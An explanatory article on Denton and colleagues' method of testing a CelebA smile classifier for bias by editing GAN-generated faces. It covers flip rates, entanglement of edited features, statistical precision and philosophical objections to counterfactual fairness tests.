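# Denton's counterfactual image analysis for detecting bias in classifiers

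## Bias testing and image generation before 2019

Counterfactual image analysis is a way to test an image classifier for bias. A researcher takes a picture of a face, changes one feature that should be irrelevant to the classifier's task, and measures how much the output changes. In 2019, a group at Google used this method on a smile classifier. They made artificial faces with an image generator, added or removed makeup, facial hair and other features, and found that the classifier's output changed even when the mouth looked nearly the same.

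*Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias* (Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2019) describes the method and its results. The paper first appeared in June 2019 as *Detecting Bias with Generative Counterfactual Face Attribute Augmentation*, by Remi Denton, Ben Hutchinson, Margaret Mitchell and Timnit Gebru. A revision in October 2020 added Andrew Zaldivar as an author and gave the paper its present title. Denton published under the first name Emily until 2023 and began publishing as Remi in November of that year, according to the entry *Remi Denton* in DBLP, a computer science bibliography.

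The method combines bias auditing with image generation. In 2019, auditing a classifier for bias mostly meant counting its errors on real photographs. Denton had written a doctoral thesis on image generation.

### What error rates can show

A classifier is a trained model that assigns an image to a category, here "smiling" or "not smiling". It usually does this by computing a score $f(x)$ between 0 and 1 for an image $x$ and comparing the score with a threshold $c$. It labels the image "smiling" if $f(x) \ge c$ and "not smiling" otherwise. Denton and colleagues set $c$ at 0.5.

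Such a classifier can make two kinds of error. The false positive rate is the share of unsmiling faces that the classifier labels "smiling". The false negative rate is the share of smiling faces that it labels "not smiling". Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate and raises the false negative rate.

A classifier has an unintended bias when its output depends systematically on a feature that people judge should not matter to the task. Researchers usually look for such bias by sorting test photographs into groups and comparing the error rates. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) did this for three commercial services that label a face as female or male, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% and 86.2% of two existing test sets, so the researchers built their own from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament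 in three African and three European countries. A dermatologist determined each person's skin type on a six-point scale.

All three services did worst on darker-skinned women, with error rates of 20.8% for Microsoft, 34.5% for Face++ and 34.7% for IBM. The highest error rate for lighter-skinned men was 0.8%. The overall accuracies, between 87.9% and 93.7%, did not reveal this gap. The services returned labels with the threshold already applied, so outsiders could not adjust it to see whether the gap would shrink.

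The African portraits tended to have lower resolution and more varied poses than the European ones, which might have fully explained the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the comparison within South Africa, where the resolution was comparable to that of the European portraits and skin types varied most. The gap remained, so picture quality could not fully explain it. Every South African portrait that Microsoft's service misclassified showed a darker-skinned woman. Buolamwini and Gebru cautioned that this did not prove skin colour was the cause, because darker skin might go together with "facial geometries or gender display norms" that were rarer in the training data.

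Any comparison between groups of real photographs is limited because the people in the groups differ in many ways at once. A statistician can adjust for some of these differences, but only for labelled features, and only where the photographs include enough examples of the rarer combinations of features.

The smile classifier itself makes a good example. Denton and colleagues trained it on CelebA, a dataset of about 200,000 celebrity photographs, each labelled for the presence or absence of 40 attributes. Before editing any images they computed ordinary error rates by group:

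| Photographs labelled | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy makeup | 19.0% | 4.1% |
| No heavy makeup | 12.3% | 9.8% |
| Lipstick | 17.5% | 4.2% |
| No lipstick | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| No beard | 15.3% | 6.4% |
| Beard | 10.7% | 11.7% |

The classifier's accuracy is similar for faces with heavy makeup (90.2%) and without (88.7%), but the mix of errors differs. The false positive rate is more than four times the false negative rate for faces with makeup, and only about a quarter higher for faces without. Lipstick and the lack of a beard are also associated with more false positives and fewer false negatives. But these features are strongly correlated in CelebA, so the table may be showing the same gap three times. The scores might be raised by makeup, long hair, or some difference in how these celebrities smile for a camera. To separate these explanations, one would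 want images of the same face with and without makeup.

### Generating images and controlling them

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is an image generator trained against a second network that learns to tell its images from real ones. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the technique in 2014, and Denton, Chintala and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Generative Image Models using a Laplacian Pyramid of Adversarial Networks*, give a compact account of it. The generator $G$ takes a list of random numbers $z$ and outputs an image $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ receives either a generated image or a real training image $h$, with equal probability, and outputs the probability that the image is real. Training adjusts both networks on one objective:

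$$\min_{G} \max_{D} \; \mathbb{E}_{h}[\log D(h)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The first term is large when $D$ gives real images a high probability, and the second is large when $D$ gives generated images a low probability. Training adjusts $D$ to raise the sum and $G$ to lower it. $G$ can lower the sum only by producing images that $D$ rates as real.

The list $z$ is the latent code of the image. It makes a GAN interesting for bias testing because a small change to the code produces a related image, and a researcher can make as many such pairs as they like. But training doesn't assign a meaning to any particular number in the code, so there is no entry for makeup, for example. Much of Denton's doctoral work at New York University dealt with the broader problem of building a generator whose inputs control separate, recognisable aspects of the image.

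Early GANs could generate small images such as handwritten digits but failed on larger ones. In the 2015 paper, Denton and colleagues split image generation into stages by scale. The first generator made a tiny image, for example 8 × 8 pixels. Each later generator took an enlarged, blurry version of the previous image, along with fresh random numbers, and added finer detail, until the image reached 64 × 64 pixels or more. Fifteen volunteers judged whether images flashed on a screen were real, giving about 10,000 answers. They judged around 40% of the new model's images to be real, compared with 10% for a plain GAN. Users could supply a class label, or fix a 4 × 4 thumbnail and generate many different scenes from it. These inputs controlled an image's category and coarse structure, but not details as specific as a hairstyle.

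Denton and Birodkar (2017), in *Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations from Video*, came closer to separating the features of the thing depicted. Their model splits each video frame into "content", which stays constant through a clip, and "pose", which changes. One network encodes content, another encodes pose, and a third reconstructs a later frame from the content of an earlier frame and the pose of the later one. Because the pose code could satisfy this requirement by carrying all the information itself, they added a discriminator that receives two pose codes and is trained to predict whether they come from the same video. They trained the pose encoder to make the discriminator's prediction as uncertain as possible. This penalizes pose codes that reveal which video they came from, which discourages the encoder from including information about the object.

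The result showed the object from one image in the position of another. When Denton and Birodkar removed the discriminator, content leaked back into the pose code. For faces, though, the division between content and pose is too coarse. Hair, makeup and skin tone stay constant through a short clip, so they would all end up in the content code together. The method also relies on an object's pose not being distinctive to a particular clip. The training signal cannot separate two factors that occur together in the data, and the later work on faces had a similar problem.

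*Stochastic Video Generation with a Learned Prior* (Denton and Fergus, 2018), the last of the three papers, is the least relevant to face editing. It separates what can be predicted from a video's earlier frames from what remains uncertain. Denton and Fergus give the example of a bouncing ball, whose path is predictable until it hits the ground, when spin or an uneven surface can send it in several directions. A model that has to make a single prediction blurs the ball at that moment. Their model has a deterministic part that predicts the next frame and a latent variable that supplies the uncertain information, with a training penalty that keeps the latent variable from carrying more than it needs to. They did not use a GAN because they associated GANs with unstable training and a lack of variety. As in the earlier papers, the aim is to decide in advance which part of a model's input carries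 which information.

Tom White's *Sampling Generative Networks* (2016) described a way to add a named feature, such as a smile, to a given face, which none of the work above did. White averaged the latent codes of smiling faces in CelebA and subtracted the average for the faces that weren't smiling. Adding the resulting "smile vector" to a face's code made the face smile. But women in CelebA smile more often than men, so subtracting White's first vector to remove a smile also made a face look more masculine. White repeated some of the photographs until smiles were equally common among both sexes, and the recomputed vector no longer had this effect. This is an early, clear case of entanglement, in which editing one feature also changes others that are correlated with it in the training data. Entanglement is a much worse problem in a bias test than in portrait retouching, because the test's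 edit is supposed to isolate a cause.

### From altered words to altered faces

A counterfactual image is an edited version of an image meant to differ from it in one chosen feature only. *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* (2020) offers the simple case of changing a person's hair colour while leaving the hairstyle and the rest of the face alone. The word "counterfactual" came into the study of fairness by way of causal modelling. Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017 that a decision is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. In symbols, for every outcome $y$ and every alternative group $a'$:

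$$P(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a}(U) = y \mid X = x, A = a) = P(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a'}(U) = y \mid X = x, A = a)$$

Here $A$ is the sensitive attribute, such as race or gender, $X$ is the other observed facts about the person, $\hat{Y}$ is the prediction, and $U$ is the background factors that the attribute does not influence. The left side describes the prediction for the person as they are. On the right, the attribute changes to $a'$ and everything it causes changes accordingly, while $U$ stays fixed. Computing this requires a causal model of what the attribute affects.

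Editing a face image alters one visible feature and is meant to keep all the others fixed, including any that might accompany it in real life. Denton and colleagues chose to edit observable characteristics rather than social groups, partly in response to objections to treating race or gender as something that can simply be switched.

Tests on text were a closer precedent. Sahaj Garg and colleagues (2019) swapped the words for identity groups in a sentence and compared a classifier's outputs. For example, a filter for toxic comments might flag "Some people are gay" but pass "Some people are straight". Denton and colleagues called their own method "the image analog" of such work. The analogy is imperfect because anyone can replace a word and see that the rest of the sentence is unchanged, but a face can't be separated into parts this way, so a generator has to redraw the whole picture.

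The earlier study that Denton and colleagues considered most similar to theirs made image pairs from real photographs of the same person with, for example, different hair lengths or expressions, and tracked the output of a gender classifier. This method guarantees realism but requires finding such photographs. Another project rendered faces by 3D simulation.

Denton's method also drew on research on interpreting neural networks, in particular Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, which Been Kim and colleagues published in 2018. Kim's method can test, for example, whether a classifier's "zebra" score depends on stripes. Researchers run striped images and random images through the network and record the activity of an inner layer. They train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of recordings, and the direction perpendicular to its boundary is the concept activation vector for stripes.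 They then compute the share of zebra pictures for which a small step in that direction would raise the zebra score. Denton and colleagues found directions in the same way but used the generator's latent codes, so a step along a direction produces a new face that people can inspect.

### The authors

Denton's co-authors had a background in auditing. Hutchinson, Mitchell, Gebru and Zaldivar all co-wrote *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, which proposed that developers publish a standard document with each trained model, including its error rates by group. Gebru had also co-written *Gender Shades*. According to SC20's *Timnit Gebru*, a conference biography, Gebru earned a doctorate in computer vision at Stanford and studied algorithmic bias at Microsoft Research before joining Google's Ethical AI team. Mitchell led that team and, according to IVADO's *Margaret Mitchell*, worked on combining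 vision with language. The team dates from 2017, when two colleagues interested in the ethics of Google's products asked Mitchell to become their manager, according to BloombergQuint's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog*.

How Denton came to join them is less clear. According to the biography for Denton's 2021 talk, *Ethical Considerations of Generative AI*, Denton completed a doctorate on generative modelling of images and video, then went to Google and was on its Ethical AI team by 2021. The biography gives neither a date nor a reason for the change of subject. DBLP lists the thesis, *Deep Generative Models of Images and Video*, under 2018, and the smile classifier paper of June 2019 is the first title on the list about fairness. Most later titles concern the social effects of AI or the datasets behind it. Judging from these titles, it seems likely that Denton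 changed fields within about a year of finishing the doctorate, and that the change began with the smile classifier paper, which applies the tools of the thesis to the new team's questions.

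## The 2019 method and what it found in a smile classifier

Denton and colleagues presented the first version of their method at a computer vision workshop and called it a proof of concept. They chose smile detection because they saw few harmful applications for it and some useful ones, such as picking frames from a stream of images. Most of the procedure consists of producing the edited faces, and the measurement is then simple arithmetic.

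### Turning codes into faces and faces into codes

The researchers trained a GAN on CelebA images of 128 × 128 pixels. Its latent code $z$ is 128 numbers drawn from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero. The design came from *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* (Karras, Aila and colleagues, 2017). This NVIDIA group first trained its networks on 4 × 4 images, then repeatedly doubled the resolution and faded in new layers, so the generator learned the broad layout of a face before the details. Denton's 2015 model also worked from coarse to fine, but used a separate generator for each scale.

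The training objective came from Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*. In this type of GAN the discriminator, called a critic, outputs an unrestricted number instead of a probability:

$$\min_{G} \max_{D} \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[D(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{z}[D(G(z))] - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\hat{x}}\big[(\lVert \nabla D(\hat{x}) \rVert_2 - 1)^2\big]$$

The first two terms train the critic to give real images $x$ higher scores than generated ones. The critic could widen that gap without limit by scaling up its outputs, so the last term penalizes slopes other than 1 at points $\hat{x}$ on straight lines between real and generated images. The weight of the penalty is $\lambda$.

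The plus sign before $\lambda$ in the 2019 paper is almost certainly a misprint, since it would reward the critic for steep slopes. Gulrajani and colleagues wrote the formula for a critic that minimizes its objective, so their penalty has a plus sign. Adapting the formula for a critic that maximizes its objective requires changing the sign of all three terms.

A GAN converts codes into images but not images into codes. CelebA's labels belong to photographs, so Denton and colleagues needed a code for each photograph they wanted to use. They kept the generator fixed, made images from random codes, and trained another network, the encoder $E$, to recover the code behind each image:

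$$\min_{E} \; \mathbb{E}_{z} \lVert z - E(G(z)) \rVert_2^2$$

This gives unlimited training data, because every generated image comes with its true code. But the encoder learns only from generated faces, so the codes it assigns to real photographs are approximations. The faces in the bias test start from fresh random codes and don't pass through the encoder, so the encoder's errors can affect the test only through the attribute vectors.

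### Finding the attribute vectors

For each CelebA attribute, the researchers computed codes for 800 photographs with the attribute and 800 without. They fitted a linear classifier to a random 80% of these codes and checked its accuracy on the rest. Such a classifier predicts that the attribute is present when $w \cdot z + b > 0$, where the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ come from the fit. Its boundary is flat, and the attribute vector is the direction perpendicular to it, scaled to length 1:

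$$d = \frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert_2}$$

Moving along $d$ raises the linear classifier's output more than moving the same distance in any other direction. If $G(z)$ is a face, $G(z+d)$ should be the same face with more of the attribute, and $G(z-d)$ should be the same face with less of it.

The paper doesn't state the variance of the Gaussian, so the relative size of this step is uncertain. A variance of 1 is plausible, because Karras and colleagues drew 128 numbers from the normal distribution when they reproduced the earlier GAN of Gulrajani and colleagues. A typical code then has a length of about $\sqrt{128} \approx 11.3$, and a step of length 1 is about 9% of that. But random codes vary along any one direction with a standard deviation of 1, so the step would move a face from the middle of the range to a point beyond about 84% of faces.

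Before fitting the vectors, Denton and colleagues made sure that smiling faces were equally common among the photographs with and without each attribute. If smiles were more common among faces with makeup, the linear classifier could use them to detect makeup, and the makeup vector would partly be a smile vector. Adding it would turn up the corners of the mouth, and the researchers would mistake the smile classifier's correct response for bias.

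They also balanced CelebA's "Male" label, though they chose not to edit faces along it. Beards, makeup and hair length are all correlated with that label, so a makeup vector computed from unbalanced data would tend to change beards and hair length too. White's *Sampling Generative Networks* (2016) had described the same problem with smiles, counting a smile in about 40% of the CelebA photographs labelled "Male" and 53% of the others. An experiment in *Distributionally Generative Augmentation for Fair Facial Attribute Classification* (2024) used a CelebA sample in which smiling was correlated with being female and young. Linear classifiers fitted to that sample gave smile directions that also changed apparent sex and age.

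Balancing can't correct the labels themselves. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2014), who created CelebA, report in *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* that a professional labelling company supplied the labels. In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) had two people independently relabel 1,000 of the images. The two disagreed about heavy makeup in 181 images, youth in 169 and lipstick in 133.

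Facial hair produced less disagreement, but its original labels were often wrong. The auditors rejected 57% of the "goatee" labels they checked and 39% of the labels that implied a beard. Short facial hair caused much of the ambiguity. A vector fitted to the goatee label may therefore add stubble or facial hair in general, so it would be unwise to read the result as a finding about goatees. Denton and colleagues warned that their edits reflect how CelebA's annotators understood and applied each label.

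### Measuring the change

The smile classifier now scores both versions of each face. Score sensitivity is the average change in the score:

$$S_f(d) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[f(G(z+d)) - f(G(z))\big]$$

The flip rates count changes in the final classification $y$, which is 1 for "smiling" and 0 for "not smiling". There are two, one for each original classification:

$$S_y^{1 \to 0}(d) = P\big(y(G(z+d)) = 0 \mid y(G(z)) = 1\big)$$

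$$S_y^{0 \to 1}(d) = P\big(y(G(z+d)) = 1 \mid y(G(z)) = 0\big)$$

Here is how the measures work on five invented faces, with the threshold at 0.5:

| Invented face | Score before | Score after | Change | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 0.95 | +0.03 | Stays "smiling" |
| B | 0.53 | 0.48 | −0.05 | Flips to "not smiling" |
| C | 0.46 | 0.55 | +0.09 | Flips to "smiling" |
| D | 0.20 | 0.31 | +0.11 | Stays "not smiling" |
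| E | 0.08 | 0.10 | +0.02 | Stays "not smiling" |

The changes add up to 0.20, so the score sensitivity is 0.20 / 5 = 0.04. One of the two faces that started as "smiling" flipped, a rate of 50%, and one of the three that started as "not smiling" flipped, a rate of 33%. Face D changed the most but didn't flip because it started far from the threshold. Face B moved against the trend, which is easier to see in the flip rates because the average partly hides it.

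### The flip rates

Denton and colleagues plotted the score sensitivity for every CelebA attribute, using steps of different sizes from $-d$ to $+d$. The average score rose or fell roughly in proportion to the size of the step. For a full step in the positive direction, they singled out six attributes that matter for fairness:

| Attribute vector added | "Smiling" to "not smiling" | "Not smiling" to "smiling" |
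|---|---|---|
| Goatee | 12.4% | 0.9% |
| Five o'clock shadow | 11.8% | 2.2% |
| Young | 7.0% | 2.6% |
| Lipstick | 1.7% | 16.3% |
| Heavy makeup | 1.6% | 12.4% |
| No beard | 0.8% | 11.8% |

When adding facial hair changed the classifier's label, the change was mostly from "smiling" to "not smiling". When adding makeup or lipstick, or removing a beard, changed the label, it was mostly in the opposite direction. Adding lipstick changed the label to "smiling" for about one in six faces that the classifier had labelled "not smiling".

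Nobody labelled the generated faces, so a flip doesn't show which of the two classifications was right. But if the expression is the same in both images, one classification must be wrong, unless the face is too ambiguous for either to be clearly correct. The makeup edit may have corrected some mistakes and caused others, but in both cases the classification depended on something other than the smile.

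As a rough comparison, the classifier was right on 89.3% of real photographs, with a false positive rate of 14.4% and a false negative rate of 6.9%. Liu and colleagues had already reported a slightly higher accuracy of 92% for smiles in CelebA, and *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (2025) gives 92.2% for a more recent network. Some of the apparent errors may be disputable labels, since Wu and colleagues' two annotators disagreed about smiling in 141 of their 1,000 images.

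The error rates for makeup, lipstick and beards appeared earlier, in the discussion of what error rates can show. For the remaining attributes they were:

| Photographs labelled | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| Young | 13.4% | 6.5% |
| Not young | 17.7% | 8.2% |
| Five o'clock shadow | 12.0% | 8.1% |
| No five o'clock shadow | 14.7% | 6.8% |
| Goatee | 10.5% | 13.0% |
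| No goatee | 14.7% | 6.7% |

Denton and colleagues published both sets of numbers but did not make the comparison that follows. If a feature lowers the smile score, the classifier should miss more smiles and falsely detect fewer on real faces with that feature. It does so for faces with five o'clock shadow or goatees. Faces with makeup, lipstick or no beard show the opposite pattern, which also agrees with the results of the edits.

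For age, the edits and the photographs agree only partly. The "young" edit mostly turned "smiling" into "not smiling", so we would expect young faces to have fewer false smiles and more missed ones. In the photographs they have fewer of both, and the classifier is more accurate on them (90.0%, against 87.2% on older faces). Young and older celebrities may differ in how clearly they smile or how well lit their pictures are, and editing a single face would not capture those differences. Or the "young" vector may change something besides age.

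The agreement on makeup and facial hair is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent experiments would be, because the generator, the attribute vectors and the photographs all come from CelebA. If women in CelebA wear more makeup and also differ from men in some other way that affects the classifier, that difference could affect both sets of numbers.

### Whether the edits changed only one feature

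Denton and colleagues found that the edits often changed more than the intended feature. Adding or removing makeup sometimes also removed or added a beard, or changed the length of the hair. They attributed this to social norms about how men and women should look, which make these features correlate in society and in CelebA. They had balanced the "Male" label only in the photographs used to fit the vectors, but the generator had learned from the whole dataset, where the correlations remained.

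A flip after the makeup edit could therefore be due to makeup, longer hair, or the loss of a beard. Any of these would still indicate a bias, since none has anything to do with smiling, but an engineer wouldn't know which feature to fix. As with the error rates, some rows of the table may also show the same effect twice. The flip rates for "goatee" and "no beard" are nearly mirror images, and the edits for makeup and lipstick may produce nearly the same face. Later methods try to separate such features more cleanly.

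A change in the mouth would be more damaging, because it could legitimately change the classifier's output. The researchers looked at series of edited faces and judged that the basic expression stayed the same for many vectors, including those for youth, blond hair, five o'clock shadow and heavy makeup. But the vector for high cheekbones visibly changed the mouth and the expression, so they concluded that its effect on the smile classifier was not meaningful evidence about bias.

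This failure occurred even though they had balanced smiling for that vector too. A likely explanation is that a smile lifts the cheeks, and balancing equalizes the number of faces labelled "smiling" but not how broadly they smile. If annotators tended to see high cheekbones in faces with broad grins, the vector would still contain a wider smile.

The audit by Wu and colleagues fits this explanation. Their two annotators disagreed about high cheekbones in 512 of 1,000 images, so their agreement was no better than chance. Yet CelebA's labels for the attribute differed in only 343 of 5,068 pairs of duplicate faces. The original annotators seem to have followed some visible cue fairly consistently, and raised cheeks are an obvious candidate.

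The same thing could happen on a smaller scale with makeup. If celebrities in heavy makeup smile more broadly for the camera, the makeup vector might widen the smile enough for a classifier to detect but too little for a person glancing at the images to notice. The 2019 paper reports no measurements of the mouth or ratings by outside viewers, though it lists human raters as future work.

Denton and colleagues ran one numerical check. They took pairs of generated faces that the classifier had labelled "smiling", picked random codes on the straight line between the two faces' codes, and generated new faces from them. The classifier labelled 98% of the new faces "smiling". The result for "not smiling" was the same. This makes it unlikely that the flips were just noise from a classifier whose output changes erratically between similar codes.

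The check doesn't test whether an edit isolates one feature or whether the classifier responds to smiles. A classifier that detected only lipstick could pass just as easily, since most codes between two faces with lipstick would presumably also give faces with lipstick. The check also samples somewhat unusual codes because, as White pointed out, the midpoint between two random Gaussian codes lies much closer to the centre than either code does. For codes of 128 numbers with variance 1, the midpoint would be about 8 from the centre, compared with 11.3 for a typical code. A code moved by one attribute vector is about 11.4 from the centre, so the bias test mostly uses codes from a region where this check takes few samples.

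### How precise the numbers are

The paper reports the flip rates without sample sizes or error bars. Faces are easy to generate, so the researchers may well have used thousands. With 1,000 faces in a starting group, a flip rate of 12% would have a standard error of about 1 percentage point, so chance could not explain the large gaps in the table. With only 100 faces in each group, chance could explain the gap for "young" (7.0% against 2.6%).

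More faces would not remove the uncertainty in the attribute vector itself, because a different set of 1,600 photographs would have produced a slightly different boundary and so a different edit. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced this way of finding directions in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. They dealt with the problem by repeating the fit, typically 500 times with different random images, and using a t-test to discard concepts whose effect was not consistent. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) and *α-TCAV* (2026) both examine this variation, and the latter explicitly treats the fitted vector as a random quantity.

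Denton and colleagues describe fitting each attribute's vector once. The contrast between facial hair and makeup is large and appears with several vectors, so it would probably remain if the vectors were refitted. The ranking within each group is much less certain. Lipstick flipped 16.3% of "not smiling" faces and heavy makeup 12.4%, but that difference could come from the particular photographs used to fit each vector, or from steps of equal length in the latent space changing the face by different amounts.

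## The 2020 revision and Denton's later view of fairness testing

The 2020 revision replaced a title that began with "Detecting Bias" with one that begins with "Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis" and mentions bias only at the end, as the purpose of the analysis. The argument also became more careful. In 2019, Denton and colleagues treated a large change in the smile score as a sign of possible bias if the edited feature was irrelevant to smiling. In the revision, they give two explanations for a large change. The classifier may respond to the feature that the researcher chose to edit, or the edit may have changed something else in the picture that the classifier responds to.

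### What the makeup edit could have changed

Either explanation could apply to the 2019 makeup edit. It flipped 12.4% of the "not smiling" faces to "smiling", but it also sometimes changed the hair length or removed a beard, and it may have widened the smile slightly.

Beard removal is unlikely to explain most of the makeup flips, though the published error rates on real photographs are only limited evidence for this. The overall rates are averages of the rates for faces with and without beards, so one can calculate the proportion of each. About 19% of the photographs that the classifier labelled "not smiling" show a beard. If the generated faces were similar and the makeup edit removed every beard, about 65% of the bearded faces would have to flip to produce the whole effect. But on real unsmiling faces, the false positive rate is less than 5 percentage points higher without a beard than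 with one.

The same calculation raises a doubt about the "no beard" edit. The edit flipped the classification of 11.8% of the "not smiling" faces, but presumably only about one in five "not smiling" faces had a beard to remove. Unless it flipped about 60% of the bearded faces, it also changed something that affected the classifier on beardless ones. Some of that may have been stubble that the annotators hadn't counted as a beard. The edit may also have made faces look more feminine in general.

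A researcher could narrow down the cause by adding makeup only to faces that already have long hair and no beard. Any flips would then have to come from the makeup, the mouth, or some feature nobody thought to check.

### Asking people what changed

To check the mouth, Denton and colleagues proposed measuring perception sensitivity, the average change in a feature that people see when they compare the original and the edited image. If $h(x, x')$ is the change in the smile that a viewer reports between images $x$ and $x'$, one can write this as:

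$$P_{\text{smile}}(d) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[h(G(z), G(z+d))\big]$$

A large score sensitivity is good evidence of bias only if people see no change in the smile. Denton and colleagues proposed using human raters to check this but did not do so, so their evidence that the makeup edit didn't change the mouth was still their own inspection of the images.

It would be safer to check the size of each change regardless of its direction than to rely on an average of zero, because an edit that widened half the smiles and narrowed the other half would also average zero. The number of answers matters too. Suppose raters see the two images in random order and choose the face that smiles more. With 100 answers, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so raters' real 55–45 preference for the face with makeup could easily be missed. With 1,000 answers, the standard error is about 1.6 points, and the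 preference would probably be detected.

Raters could also judge hair length, facial hair and the makeup itself. That would show how much each edit changed the face, and whether lipstick had a larger effect than heavy makeup only because the lipstick edit was stronger.

Human judgement may have the same bias as the classifier. The revision cites a 2002 study by Patricia Le Gal and Vicki Bruce on whether people judge a face's sex and expression independently. If lipstick makes a mouth look more like a smile to people too, raters will report a wider smile, and the researchers will wrongly conclude that the classifier responded to a real change. Measuring the position of the corners of the mouth would avoid this problem, although a smile also involves the cheeks and eyes.

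### Counting flips

The 2019 paper had defined a rate for flips in either direction, besides the separate rates for each. The revision has a different measure:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[y(G(z+d)) - y(G(z))\big]$$

The measure is the net change in the share of faces classified as "smiling" after an edit. A flip to "smiling" counts as +1 and a flip to "not smiling" as −1, so opposite flips cancel. Denton and colleagues mistakenly describe it as the likelihood that an edit flips the classification, though they acknowledge later in the paper that it does not show how many classifications flipped.

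The difference is easy to see with 1,000 faces, half of them originally classified as "smiling". The first two rows below use the 2019 flip rates, and the third is invented:

| Edit | Flips to "smiling" | Flips to "not smiling" | All flips | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy makeup | 62 | 8 | 7.0% | +5.4 points |
| Young | 13 | 35 | 4.8% | −2.2 points |
| Invented edit | 50 | 50 | 10.0% | 0 |

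The invented edit flips the most labels, yet its net change is zero. The net measure helps predict how many more faces a system will label "smiling", but the two separate flip rates from 2019 contain more information.

Denton and colleagues also found that the edits changed scores more for faces that originally scored between 0.3 and 0.7 than for faces that scored near 0 or 1. This is probably partly because classifiers of this kind usually produce their score with an S-shaped function that is steepest in the middle. An edit that raises a score from 0.50 to 0.62 would raise a score of 0.95 only to 0.97 if it changed the function's input by the same amount. So the classifier doesn't necessarily rely more on makeup when the expression is ambiguous. But faces in the middle are also the ones whose classification flips, so a test made up of broad grins and blank stares would miss most of the effect.

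### What the test can show about causes

Denton and colleagues make two statements in the revision that seem to conflict. They write that their test can show that image features cause changes in the classifier's output, but also that the latent space does not model how attributes cause one another.

Both statements are correct because they are about different things. The classifier is a fixed function, so if it gives different outputs for two images, some difference between the images must have caused that. The only uncertainty is which difference was responsible.

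The generator has learned which attributes tend to appear together, but not why. Aging turns hair grey, but dyeing grey hair doesn't make anyone younger. The generator's latent space doesn't capture this causal direction, so an edit meant to darken grey hair could also smooth the skin. An edited face is therefore another image on which to test the classifier, but not a prediction of how a person would look if one fact about them had been different, which Kusner's definition of counterfactual fairness would require.

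### The label they declined to edit

Denton and colleagues chose smile detection partly to avoid more dangerous tasks. They argued that some facial analysis can increase injustice "regardless of how balanced the classification performance is", and said that face recognition and gender classification have great potential for abuse. Such a system could still be unacceptable even if a bias test helped make it more accurate for everyone.

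They also declined to make an attribute vector from CelebA's "Male" label. It wasn't clear to them whether the label was meant to record gender or sex, neither of which is binary. Reporting results for "Male" and "not Male" would implicitly endorse sorting people into two opposite categories, which harms people who fit neither. Because CelebA consists of celebrities, its range of gender expression is also narrow. Editing images along the label would change a set of features associated with men or women in Hollywood, and the resulting pictures might reinforce the idea that people should look that way. They thought this risk would remain even if a careful explanation accompanied the pictures. In general, they advised avoiding edits based on "unstable social constructs like gender" and instead editing features that are mostly objective, such as facial hair.

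A philosophical objection also influenced them. In an audit study, researchers might send employers identical applications under names that suggest different races, and treat any difference in replies as the effect of race. Issa Kohler-Hausmann argued in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (2019) that this misunderstands race. The title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which Murphy wears white makeup to see how New York treats a white man.

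Kohler-Hausmann's fundamental objection to such tests is that an experiment can treat race as a separate treatment only by reducing it to outward signs, such as skin colour or a name. Those signs matter because of a history that includes slavery, colonization and segregation, and they affect how people interpret everything else about a person. On this view, two applicants who are "identical except for race" are not identical in the relevant sense. Calling a decision discriminatory therefore requires an account of what the category means socially and a moral theory of how people in it should be treated. She considers the more usual objection, that nobody can really change a person's race, a practical difficulty that audit studies can work around.

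Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, reached a similar conclusion by examining theories of race. If races don't exist, there is nothing to change. If race is a product of social history and power, one can't change it for one individual while keeping the rest of the world the same. Only a theory that treats race as a biological trait fits the method comfortably, and they reject that theory as scientifically outdated. They also reject the reply that an experiment need only change how an observer perceives race, because the experimenter must still decide what race is before defining what it means to perceive it.

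### Whether beards and makeup escape the objection

Denton and colleagues answered that they edited visible characteristics, which may correlate with a social group but "neither constitute nor are determined by the group". This is plausible for individuals, since a man can wear lipstick and a woman need not.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, make the answer harder to accept. They distinguish the causes of a thing from the features that make it what it is. Attending Mass, for example, is part of what defines the category "Catholic", not a cause or effect of it. If one Catholic stops attending, Mass keeps its Catholic meaning. They argue that sex as a social status also consists partly of the practices and expectations that causal diagrams treat as its effects. By this reasoning, makeup remains associated with women no matter whose face the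 generator draws it on.

In another of their examples, an admissions officer rejects applicants with attached earlobes. The decision is irrational and perhaps unkind, but it isn't discrimination in the usual sense, because earlobes have no social significance. If people with attached earlobes were steered away from mathematics and treated as a lower class of person, the same decision would be discriminatory.

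A smile classifier that responded to earlobes would also be defective, but few people would call it unfair. When it responds to makeup, we suspect unfairness because of who wears makeup. The objection therefore doesn't apply to editing an observable feature just to measure the classifier's response, since adding lipstick to a picture is a well-defined change and nobody has to claim that it changes the person's gender. It still applies when the edit is used to test for gender bias, because a finding of gender bias depends on what makeup means in society, which the pictures don't show.

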